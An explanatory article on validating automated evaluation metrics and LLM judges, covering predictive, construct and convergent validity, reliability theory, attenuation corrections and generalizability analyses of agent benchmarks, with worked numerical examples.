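# Predictive, construct and convergent validity of automated evaluation metrics

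## What it means to validate an automated metric

An automated evaluation metric is a program that scores an AI system's output or behaviour without a person judging each case. Developers use such metrics to compare systems, choose which version of a model to release and follow progress over time. Programs can score outputs faster and more cheaply than people can. For machine translation, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, still call human evaluation the most reliable method, but they consider it too slow and costly to repeat regularly when new models appear every month. To validate an automated metric is to find out whether its scores mean what people take them to mean.

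Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from test scores. Over a century, they have developed ways to check these inferences, including predictive, construct and convergent validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It uses the definition from the 2014 professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Under this definition, a metric's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. The same score might be good enough for ranking chat systems but useless for screening medical advice.

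### From an answer to a benchmark score

The simplest metrics compare words. BLEU, a long-standing metric for translation, measures how many short word sequences a system's translation shares with one or more reference translations. It is not trained on human judgments, and a good translation scores poorly if its wording differs from the references.

A learned metric is itself a trained model. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) contrasts BLEU with COMET, which feeds a translation through a language model and then a regression fitted to human judgments, and therefore correlates better with human evaluations. Juraska and colleagues at Google built another learned metric, MetricX-25, from Gemma 3, an open-weights language model. They gave the model an output layer that produces a single number, then trained it on ratings from the yearly WMT translation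 evaluations. Some ratings came mostly from non-experts, who scored each translation from 0 to 100. Others came from professional translators, who marked individual errors and generally gave a penalty of one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The finished model predicts the rating that people would give a new translation.

An LLM judge needs no such training because it is a general-purpose large language model prompted to evaluate something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common formats, in which the judge scores one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, picks the better of two responses, or grades a response against a reference answer. The judge can also write a rationale, which a word-overlap count cannot do.

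All these metrics are used in the same way. An evaluator gives a system a fixed set of prompts, or items. The system produces an output for each item, the metric turns each output into an item score, and the evaluator averages the item scores into one score for the system. Researchers call the items and scoring rule together a benchmark. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, compare it to a school exam, with the metric as the marking scheme. As with an exam, people then read the system's score as a sign of something broader than its performance on those items.

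A validation study can test a metric at the item level, on single outputs, or at the system level, on each system's average score, and the results can differ. Juraska and colleagues compared their main version of MetricX-25 with its predecessor on English-to-German translation. Agreement with human raters rose from 53.2 to 55.5 per cent for single segments but fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent for whole systems. They computed agreement slightly differently at the two levels, and system-level figures vary more. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes on individual items, so a metric that often picks the wrong answer from a pair can still rank systems fairly well.

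### An invented example: scoring helpfulness

Suppose a company pays people to rate how helpful several thousand chatbot answers are, and trains a model on their ratings to score the helpfulness of new answers from 0 to 100. This model is a learned metric. The company then gives the same prompts to 20 chat systems, scores every answer with the model, and ranks the systems by their average scores. Buyers and developers will see this ranking.

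Helpfulness here is a construct, a property that the score should reflect but nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance. AI researchers also use the word for attributes of models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats mathematical ability as a construct, arguing that users care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it performs on any particular mathematics benchmark.

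A criterion, by contrast, is an outcome or trusted measure that the company can observe, obtain separately from the metric, and use to check it. It could be ratings by a panel of experts, or the share of users who report a month later that the system solved their problem. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks. The employer is interested only in the job performance that the test may predict, not in whether a worker can manipulate blocks.

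A claim about a construct needs more evidence than a claim that can be tested directly. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Little more evidence is needed to claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and anyone who doubts this can test it on those questions. The claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert concerns a construct, and no single test can settle it.

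### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Most checks on a metric produce a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. When one set comes from the metric and the other from a criterion, psychologists call the correlation a validity coefficient. Three kinds of correlation are common. The table shows invented average scores from the metric and an expert panel for five of the 20 systems.

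| System | Metric average (0–100) | Expert average (0–10) | Rank by metric | Rank by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 60 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie along a straight line when one column of averages is plotted against the other. Its numerator is the sum, across systems, of the product of each system's differences from the two column means. Here the means are 70 and 6, and the sum is 65. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared differences, √(250 × 20), or about 70.7. Dividing the two gives an r of 0.92.

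Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks. When there are no ties, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The ranks of B and C each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.90.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares how the metric and the experts order each pair of systems. Five systems make ten pairs. The metric and the experts agree on nine and disagree on one, B against C, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. All 20 systems make 190 pairs, and a τ of 0.80 would mean that the metric ordered 19 of them differently from the experts.

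The same data thus yield 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80, so an r in one paper that is higher than a τ in another does not show that the first paper's metric is better. If system E's metric average dropped from 60 to 10, the ranks would not change, so ρ and τ would stay the same, but r would fall to 0.84. All three coefficients ignore the overall level of the scores. A metric that gave every system 15 points too many would have the same correlations. This error would not affect a ranking, but it would matter a good deal to a company that releases any system scoring above 75.

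Practice varies. Xiao and colleagues define the validity coefficient using Pearson's r but report their own results in Kendall's τ. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) finds all three in the literature on LLM judges.

### Three checks that overlap

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a criterion observed later or in new conditions. The helpfulness metric has high predictive validity if the systems that score highest today solve the most problems for their users over the following months.

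Convergent validity is the extent to which different measures of the same construct agree. The company could have an LLM judge grade the same answers for helpfulness, or survey users, and check whether the 20 systems rank in roughly the same order.

Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. The company needs to know whether its score tracks helpfulness or instead tracks length, politeness or a confident tone, which the original raters may have rewarded without noticing.

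Predictive, construct and convergent validity are not three parallel kinds of validity, each with its own test. Predictive and concurrent validity together make up criterion validity, and Cronbach and Meehl describe a single procedure for both. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent criterion measure for the same subjects, and computes a correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is obtained some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both are obtained at about the same time. Their example of concurrent validity is a multiple-choice spelling test proposed as a substitute for dictation. An automated metric proposed as a substitute for human raters is in much the same position.

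Convergent validity usually counts as one kind of evidence for construct validity. Another is discriminant validity, which is how little a measure agrees with measures of different constructs. If a helpfulness score agreed with other helpfulness measures, but agreed just as well with a word count, it would have convergent evidence in its favour, but there would still be reason to doubt that it measures helpfulness.

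Many theorists treat construct validity as the whole of validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, included criterion-related evidence within it because a correlation between a test and an outcome ought to make sense in terms of what each is supposed to measure. Other theorists keep the kinds of validity separate, but they still have reason to check what a metric measures, even when it predicts well. If the company's metric gives flattering answers higher scores, and users keep returning to systems that flatter them, the score would predict repeat use very well, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a measure of helpfulness. Conversely, a sound measure of helpfulness might fail to predict which system sells best if buyers choose on price.

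The interpretation of a correlation also depends on whether the second measure deserves to be called a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl consider a test for "compulsive rigidity" that treats counting the dots in a figure as a supposed sign of rigidity and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening a blotter. When two measures of equal standing disagree, either measure could be wrong or the construct itself could be ill-conceived, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine which.

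### A short history

Early test developers considered a test valid if it correlated with an outside criterion. According to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments, and they dropped measures that did not, such as reaction time. L. L. Thurstone later called this conception of validity obsolete, since no judge could give ratings worth correlating with for many finer mental abilities. Between 1950 and 1954, an American Psychological Association committee working out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test introduced the term "construct validity" for cases where no adequate criterion exists. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both worked on the idea for the committee, published the classic account in 1955. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod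 Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that validation means agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They added that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else, and they devised a table of correlations that shows both problems.

Researchers in language technology already correlated metrics with human ratings, mostly without the theory behind the practice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), published at a computing conference in 2021, set out that theory for a machine learning audience. One of its cases is a type of program that American health systems use to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. Many of these programs used a patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so they had cost less and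 the programs underrated their needs. Out-of-sample accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, would not have revealed the problem, because the programs could still predict costs accurately. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues applied the approach to metrics for generated text. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), which Jacobs and Wallach co-authored, applied convergent and discriminant reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Everyday practice has changed less. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found widespread vague definitions and missing reliability checks, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers still typically validate LLM judges by their alignment with human judgments.

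### The same words in different AI papers

Researchers classify types of validity in different ways. Xiao and colleagues use concurrent validity for cases where a validated reference measure exists and construct validity for cases where it does not. Under construct validity they include convergent validity, divergent validity (their name for discriminant validity) and factorial validity, which concerns whether scores group together as theory predicts. They leave out predictive validity but acknowledge its importance, and they encourage others to build datasets that record how models perform in the real world. Salaudeen and colleagues use five main categories: criterion validity, which includes predictive and concurrent validity; construct validity, which includes convergent and discriminant validity; and three others, which cover a test's content, how far its results generalise and the consequences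 of using it. They explicitly decline to follow Messick in treating all validity as construct validity.

Jacobs and Wallach include convergent and predictive validity among seven aspects of construct validity. Their version of predictive validity has no requirement about time, but the score must predict some property that theory connects with the construct and that is not already part of the measure. Machine learning engineers might instead hold back a tenth of the company's human ratings and show that the metric reproduces them, but this would not meet the requirement. Such out-of-sample prediction would show that the model had learned how these raters rate, but not whether a high score is associated with anything else that helpfulness ought to bring about.

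The terminology is most confusing for the most common kind of study, which correlates a metric with human ratings collected at the same time. Xiao and colleagues call the result concurrent validity, while Chehbouni and colleagues call it convergent validity. Terms also vary for comparisons between benchmarks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses "concurrent" for agreement between two benchmarks of the same ability, where most authors would use "convergent", and notes that machine learning researchers have been discussing the matter as "external validity".

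Concurrent and convergent validity are most clearly distinguished by the status of the other measure. If the company accepts its expert panel as the standard, the study is about concurrent validity, and every disagreement counts against the metric. If the panel is one fallible measure among several, the study is about convergent validity, and a disagreement may be the panel's error. Some definitions of convergent validity, including that of Jacobs and Wallach, also require that the other measure has already been validated. Desai and colleagues observe that few benchmarks, if any, meet this requirement, so they compare whole groups of benchmarks and use the term "convergence" instead of "convergent validity".

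Researchers often treat human ratings as a standard without establishing that they are a good one. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a collection of expert-rated news summaries that many researchers use to validate LLM judges. The original raters assessed five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written definition of fluency. Of three later papers that used LLM judges on the same data, one left fluency undefined and another used its own definition. The judges' scales also differed, running from 1 to 3 in one paper and from 1 to 100 in another.

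## Reliability: how noise limits every validity check

A metric and a panel of experts can disagree even when both measure the right thing, because their scores contain noise. An LLM judge may give an answer 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next, and a chat system may score well because the benchmark happened to include prompts that suited it. Such noise lowers the correlation between two measures, so a low validity coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing how far noise could have lowered it.

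### True scores and error

Classical test theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in the early 1900s, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The theory assumes that the error averages zero over repeated measurements and is unrelated to the true score. The variances (average squared distances from the mean) then add up, so Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability, R, is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

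R = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

Suppose the 20 chat systems' average helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100, and error accounts for 19 of that 100. The metric's reliability, R, is then 0.81. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one system's score, is the standard deviation times √(1 − R), or about 4.4 points.

A system's true score can differ from its real helpfulness. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the same model to numbers computed from trained models, and they define the target as the mean over all possible repetitions. Under this definition, if a metric adds ten points to every long answer, the bonus is part of the true score because it recurs on every repetition. Xiao and colleagues call persistent errors like this systematic and count them against a metric's validity. Only random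 errors, which cancel out over repeated measurement, lower its reliability.

### Estimating reliability

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated measurements. To measure test-retest reliability, they run the metric twice on the same outputs and correlate the two sets of system averages. The two sets have the same true scores but unrelated errors, so their covariance is Var(T). Pearson's r is this covariance divided by Var(X), which equals R. This works only if the true scores stay the same and the errors are equally large on both occasions. A metric such as BLEU always gives the same output the same score, so its test-retest reliability is 1 regardless of its other faults.

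Running a metric twice reveals nothing about the luck of which items the benchmark contains. Coefficient alpha, which Lee Cronbach published in 1951, estimates this from a single run. If a benchmark has J items, Y_j is a system's score on item j, and X is its total score, then

α = J/(J − 1) × [1 − ΣVar(Y_j) / Var(X)]

where each variance is taken across systems. If the items had nothing in common, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If the systems that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the totals spread out more. With ten items that each have a variance of 1, and totals with a variance of 40, alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/40), or 0.83. When errors on different items are independent, alpha is a lower bound on the reliability of the total.

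Averaging reduces noise at a predictable rate. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over K repetitions from the reliability of one:

R_K = K × R₁ / (1 + (K − 1) × R₁)

Li and Ni tested language models on benchmark questions in 16 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. For every model, a single configuration measured question difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging over four configurations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.88.

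Xiao and colleagues estimated test-retest reliability, which they call "stability", and alpha, which they call "consistency", for 16 types of automated metric. They used SummEval's collection of 17 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Most metrics were highly stable. The exception was G-Eval, an LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before it scores. Some versions of it fell below the conventional threshold of 0.9, and it was more stable with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. ROUGE, a family of metrics that count word sequences shared with a reference summary, had a problem with consistency instead. The longer the sequences, the more a system's score depended on which articles were in the test set. An evaluator can average an unstable judge's scores over several runs, but fixing inconsistency requires more articles.

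Xiao and colleagues give an example using METEOR, which matches words while allowing for synonyms and different word endings. They first transformed the scores to an approximately normal distribution, so the units are not ordinary METEOR points. The systems' averages had a standard deviation of 0.38 and the consistency was 0.966, so the standard error was 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07. They conclude that a difference of less than 0.07 between two systems is of limited interest.

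That threshold is too lenient, because the difference between two scores contains the error in each. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.07, or about 0.10. Noise alone would separate two equally good systems by 0.07 or more about half the time. A threshold that noise would exceed only one time in 20 would be about 0.19, which is half the standard deviation of the whole field. In the helpfulness example, the standard error of a difference is about 6 points, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better.

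### The ceiling on a validity coefficient

Let X be the metric's score and Y the criterion, each with its own true score and error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to both true scores, they contribute nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which equals the covariance of T_X and T_Y. They do still add to the variance of each measure. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

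r(X, Y) = r(T_X, T_Y) × √(R_X × R_Y)

The correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √(R_X × R_Y). If the helpfulness metric has a reliability of 0.81 and the expert panel 0.64, the observed correlation can be at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the true scores correlate perfectly. Removing all noise from the panel's ratings would raise this ceiling to 0.90, whereas removing it from the metric would raise it only to 0.80.

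Rearranging the equation gives Spearman's correction for attenuation (the shrinking of correlations by noise). Dividing an observed correlation of 0.54 by 0.72 gives 0.75, an estimate of how strongly the metric and the panel would correlate if neither had any random error.

Unreliable measurements can put a low ceiling on validity coefficients in AI research. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns the use of language models in psychology, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its validity coefficient could not exceed about 0.63, even against a perfectly reliable criterion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings of occupations, found even lower reliability in the human ratings. The auditors randomly split the raters into two halves 200 times, and the median correlation between the halves' average ratings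 was only 0.049. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ratings of the full group have a reliability of 0.093, so even a noise-free judge could not correlate with them above about 0.30. A judge with a correlation of 0.25 would look poor but be close to that ceiling.

The auditors warn that this ceiling depends on the theory's assumptions and on a very uncertain estimate of reliability. Their interval for the correlation between halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to ceilings between 0.14 and 0.40. The ceiling also depends on what is being compared. For whole families of occupations, the same ratings had a reliability of 0.731, which would put the ceiling at about 0.85. The formula describes a whole population, so the correlation in a small sample can exceed the ceiling by chance.

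### When correcting for noise misleads

Spearman's correction is unstable when the reliability estimates it divides by are small and uncertain. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* tested the correction on simulated data that fitted its assumptions well. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni got more extreme values with real data. They took two scores for how difficult a training image is for a model to learn, averaged each over two training runs, and correlated them within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

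They also proved that using separate training runs for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve the problem. If a reliability estimate can fall just above zero, the expected squared error of the corrected value is infinite. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 with no correction to 0.048.

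*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that noise can inflate a correlation as well as shrink it, and that Spearman's correction holds only for additive, uncorrelated errors. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. Spearman's correction makes such inflation worse, because it divides a correlation that is already too high by a number below one. When they took the two scores from different runs and used all 50,000 images, their cautious method raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

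Metrics and human raters often share errors too, because they usually score the same outputs. If a chat system happens to answer the chosen prompts unusually well, both its metric score and its human rating will rise. Alpha counts this luck as error in each measure, but the two measures share that error, so correcting with both alphas will overstate their agreement.

A corrected coefficient also describes a hypothetical metric without noise. The company will rank systems with its noisy scores, so theRELEVANT figure for that purpose is the observed correlation of 0.54. The corrected value of 0.75 helps it decide whether reducing noise would be worthwhile. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the observed correlations, reliabilities and sample sizes alongside the corrected values. It also notes that the correction is exact for Pearson's correlation but only approximate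 for rank correlations, which are common in metric research.

### Whose reliability is it?

Reliability is a ratio, so it depends on how much the things being measured differ, as well as on the size of the errors. *The reliability paradox* examines a version of this problem in psychology, where robust cognitive tasks do not produce reliable individual differences. A task that affects almost everyone to the same degree demonstrates the effect well but leaves little difference between people to measure.

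*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how the same dependence can produce false conclusions about a judge. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and Zhu built every answer from a known subset of them, so the correct verdicts were known without human marking. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each element was present. In one case, it credited an answer about how refrigerators work with a point about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72 per cent of those verdicts were wrong.

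For yes-or-no items such as these, alpha takes a form known as the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σp_j(1 − p_j) / Var(X)]

Here K is the number of elements, p_j is the share of answers credited with element j, and X is an answer's total. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A scorer that never made a mistake would therefore have had almost the same KR-20 as the judge, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's own reliability.

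KR-20 cannot isolate the judge's effect when one judge with one prompt gives every verdict, because the judge never varies. The verdicts form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each element, and the formula compares variation between rows and columns. If the judge is lenient throughout one answer, that answer looks better than it is, while leniency on one element across all answers makes that element look easy. The judge's other mistakes can't be distinguished from the ordinary unevenness of answers that contain some elements and lack others.

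The close match was partly luck. When Zhu added errors independently to the correct verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to an average of 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised KR-20 to 0.522. With usable verdicts on only 13 questions, the data are also compatible with a difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

Simulations give firmer evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the judge. Zhu held a simulated judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent and varied how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each element, and 0.68 when the chances varied widely. A judge with a 10 per cent error rate and one with a 20 per cent error rate both came out at about 0.45, because the second judge marked a more varied set of answers. (A narrow range of cases lowers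 validity coefficients as well.)

Zhu's data also show the danger of shared errors. The judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. The two KR-20 values give a ceiling of 0.52, so correcting 0.92 for unreliability would give an impossible 1.76. The correction fails because KR-20 treats the choice of ten elements as a source of error, but both sets of totals used the same ten and so shared that error.

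Zhu proposes computing every reliability statistic on gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are close, the statistic mostly describes the test set. The same check showed that the dependability index is not the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, though it looks like one. With a pass mark of five elements, the index was 0.60 on the judge's verdicts and 0.54 on the gold labels, while 93 per cent of the judge's decisions were correct. Compared with the gold labels, the judge accepted 10.4 per cent of absent elements and rejected only 0.1 per cent of present ones, so it would pass too many answers.

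A team without gold labels can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much its scores change. Rerunning the same prompt is a poor substitute. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, which gives a reliability of 1 however bad the scores are. Zhu simulated studies in which a judge scored 210 answers under three wordings. On average, the studies recovered the effect of wording, even for a judge that never varied under a fixed prompt, but single studies were imprecise. For that judge, the middle 90 per cent of dependability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. The dependability coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ.

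### Separating the sources of noise

Classical test theory puts all noise into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the noise among the conditions that could have been different, such as the task, the judge or the prompt wording. Researchers can then work out which conditions to vary more.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. Nine of their 22 benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton run, and the other 13 come from the Harbor Index collection. They fitted a statistical model to the record of which tasks each agent solved to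 estimate how much of the variation came from models, scaffolds, tasks and the interactions between them.

An interaction is an advantage that depends on a combination. If one model does unusually well with one scaffold, its lead may vanish with another. Let V_M be the variance between models, V_MT and V_MS the variances of the model-by-task and model-by-scaffold interactions, and V_e the remaining variance. When evaluators run every model on n_T tasks with n_S scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is

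R(model) = V_M / [V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_e/(n_T × n_S)]

The formula omits the average difficulty of the tasks because a hard task lowers every model's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. It omits the general quality of the scaffolds for the same reason, provided that every model uses the same scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_T. Suppose V_M and V_MS are both 1, V_MT is 2 and V_e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Ten times as many tasks would raise it to 0.66, and it could not exceed 0.67 however many tasks were added. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77.

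The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. A buyer who will use the pair unchanged does not need to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, so differences between scaffolds, and between combinations of model and scaffold, now count as signal and move to the numerator. All the remaining noise terms shrink as the number of tasks grows, so enough tasks can bring reliability arbitrarily close to 1.

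Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities for the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed model–scaffold pairs | Underlying models | Underlying models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
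| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks in the table but the least reliable ranking of models. Across the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks could raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which agent to buy even if it is unreliable for judging which company has trained the better model.

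The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated reliability of rankings from one scaffold to another was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from nearly zero to 0.58. The results also depend on which models were compared. Hardy and colleagues point out that a benchmark may rank closely matched leading models unreliably and still separate a more varied group. A reliable ranking also does not imply reliable scores, because harder tasks may lower every score without changing the order.

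Rankings of agents' general abilities are more reliable when the tasks come from many benchmarks rather than one. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of concentrating them in one, would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data, which they used only for this kind of pooled analysis, showed a similar pattern.

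All of this requires the evaluator to decide in advance which differences count as noise. Li and Ni suggest asking whether the reported result specifies the condition. "Two-shot accuracy", for example, means the prompt contained two solved examples, so the number of examples is part of what is being measured and evaluators should not average over it. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and led by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal.

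### Reliable but invalid

Counting the words in an answer is perfectly repeatable but doesn't measure helpfulness. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a less obvious case in a study of 348 organisations and individuals who had responded to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. All had submitted a text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A large language model, Qwen3.5, rated the concern each text expressed about safety, rights and whether AI decisions can be explained, each from 0 to 5. The ratings agreed almost perfectly over five runs, with reliabilities above 0.99, but their correlations with the matching survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

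Variation between runs cannot account for this, because a reliability of 0.99 would reduce a correlation by less than 1 per cent. Noise in the survey is also an unlikely explanation, at least for safety. For a true correlation of even 0.30 to produce the observed 0.03, the reliability of the survey answers would have to be below 0.01.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point instead to a difference in what was being measured. The model was told to look for talk of safety risks in the text, whereas survey respondents reported how concerned they were. Business associations expressed far more concern in their public submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. The researchers do not treat the survey as the truth, since question wording and format also affect people's answers. The ratings may be a fair measure of what organisations choose to emphasise in public, but they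 are a poor substitute for asking the organisations how worried they are.

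## Predictive validity: does the score forecast what happens later?

People usually consult a metric to make a decision. The company that ranked 20 chat systems for helpfulness wants to know which one will solve the most problems for its customers after it signs a contract. Predictive validity is how well the ranking forecasts that outcome.

A validity coefficient can be converted into the chance of choosing well. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems also has the better outcome with probability

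1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If scores and later outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems also does better later 61 per cent of the time when the correlation (r) is 0.35, 75 per cent when it is 0.70 and 86 per cent when it is 0.90. Employment tests typically have coefficients of around 0.35, and employers can still profit from them because a small advantage adds up over hundreds of hires. A company that chooses a single chat system makes only one choice, so the advantage has no chance to add up.

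### Forecasting, agreement and fit

Most validation studies of automated metrics are concurrent, so they don't test whether scores predict later outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examines 13 studies that correlated LLM judges' scores with human experts' ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and tended to be lowest for open-ended counselling. These figures can help a hospital decide whether an LLM judge can replace an expert rater. They are weaker evidence that the systems a judge scores highly will do well with patients, because the judge and the expert may miss the same problems in a transcript.

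Fit to existing data is even weaker evidence. Suppose the company tries ten candidate metrics on 20 systems whose outcomes it already knows, and keeps the one with the highest correlation. If all ten were unrelated noise, the chosen metric's correlation would still average about 0.35, and it would fall to about zero on new systems.

A variable can predict an outcome well without causing it. For example, newer chat systems tend to be more helpful than older ones, so release date predicts helpfulness, but re-releasing an old system with a new date would not make it more helpful.

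A study of predictive validity therefore has to meet four conditions:

- The investigator fixes the metric, including any judge model and its prompt, before anyone knows the outcomes.
- The people who supply the criterion work independently of the metric and do not see its scores.
- The systems, tasks or users in the test played no part in building the metric.
- The investigator states what the scores are for. A buyer choosing among 20 systems needs the right order, while a company with a minimum standard for release needs the right level.

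### What the metric adds to a cheap predictor

A metric can forecast well and still not be worth paying for, because free information may forecast the same outcome. For example, if larger models solve more problems, model size also forecasts how many problems a model will solve. Incremental validity is how much the forecast improves when people add the metric to the predictors they already have.

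The usual test compares two regressions. The first predicts the criterion from the easily obtained predictors alone, and the second adds the metric. R² is the share of the criterion's variance that a regression accounts for, so the increase in R² measures how much the metric adds to the prediction.

*Gold vs. Translation* applies this test to machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in English. Its criteria are tests written in the local language, and its easily obtained predictors are model size and a reading test in that language. The design is concurrent because it compares benchmarks with one another, but a forecasting study would use the same calculation. The table shows four of its seven comparisons, each with 29 models.

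| Local test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU (Kendall's τ) | Increase in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish university entrance and professional exams) | 0.89 | 0.128 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 0.88 | 0.024 |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence exams) | 0.82 | 0.009 |
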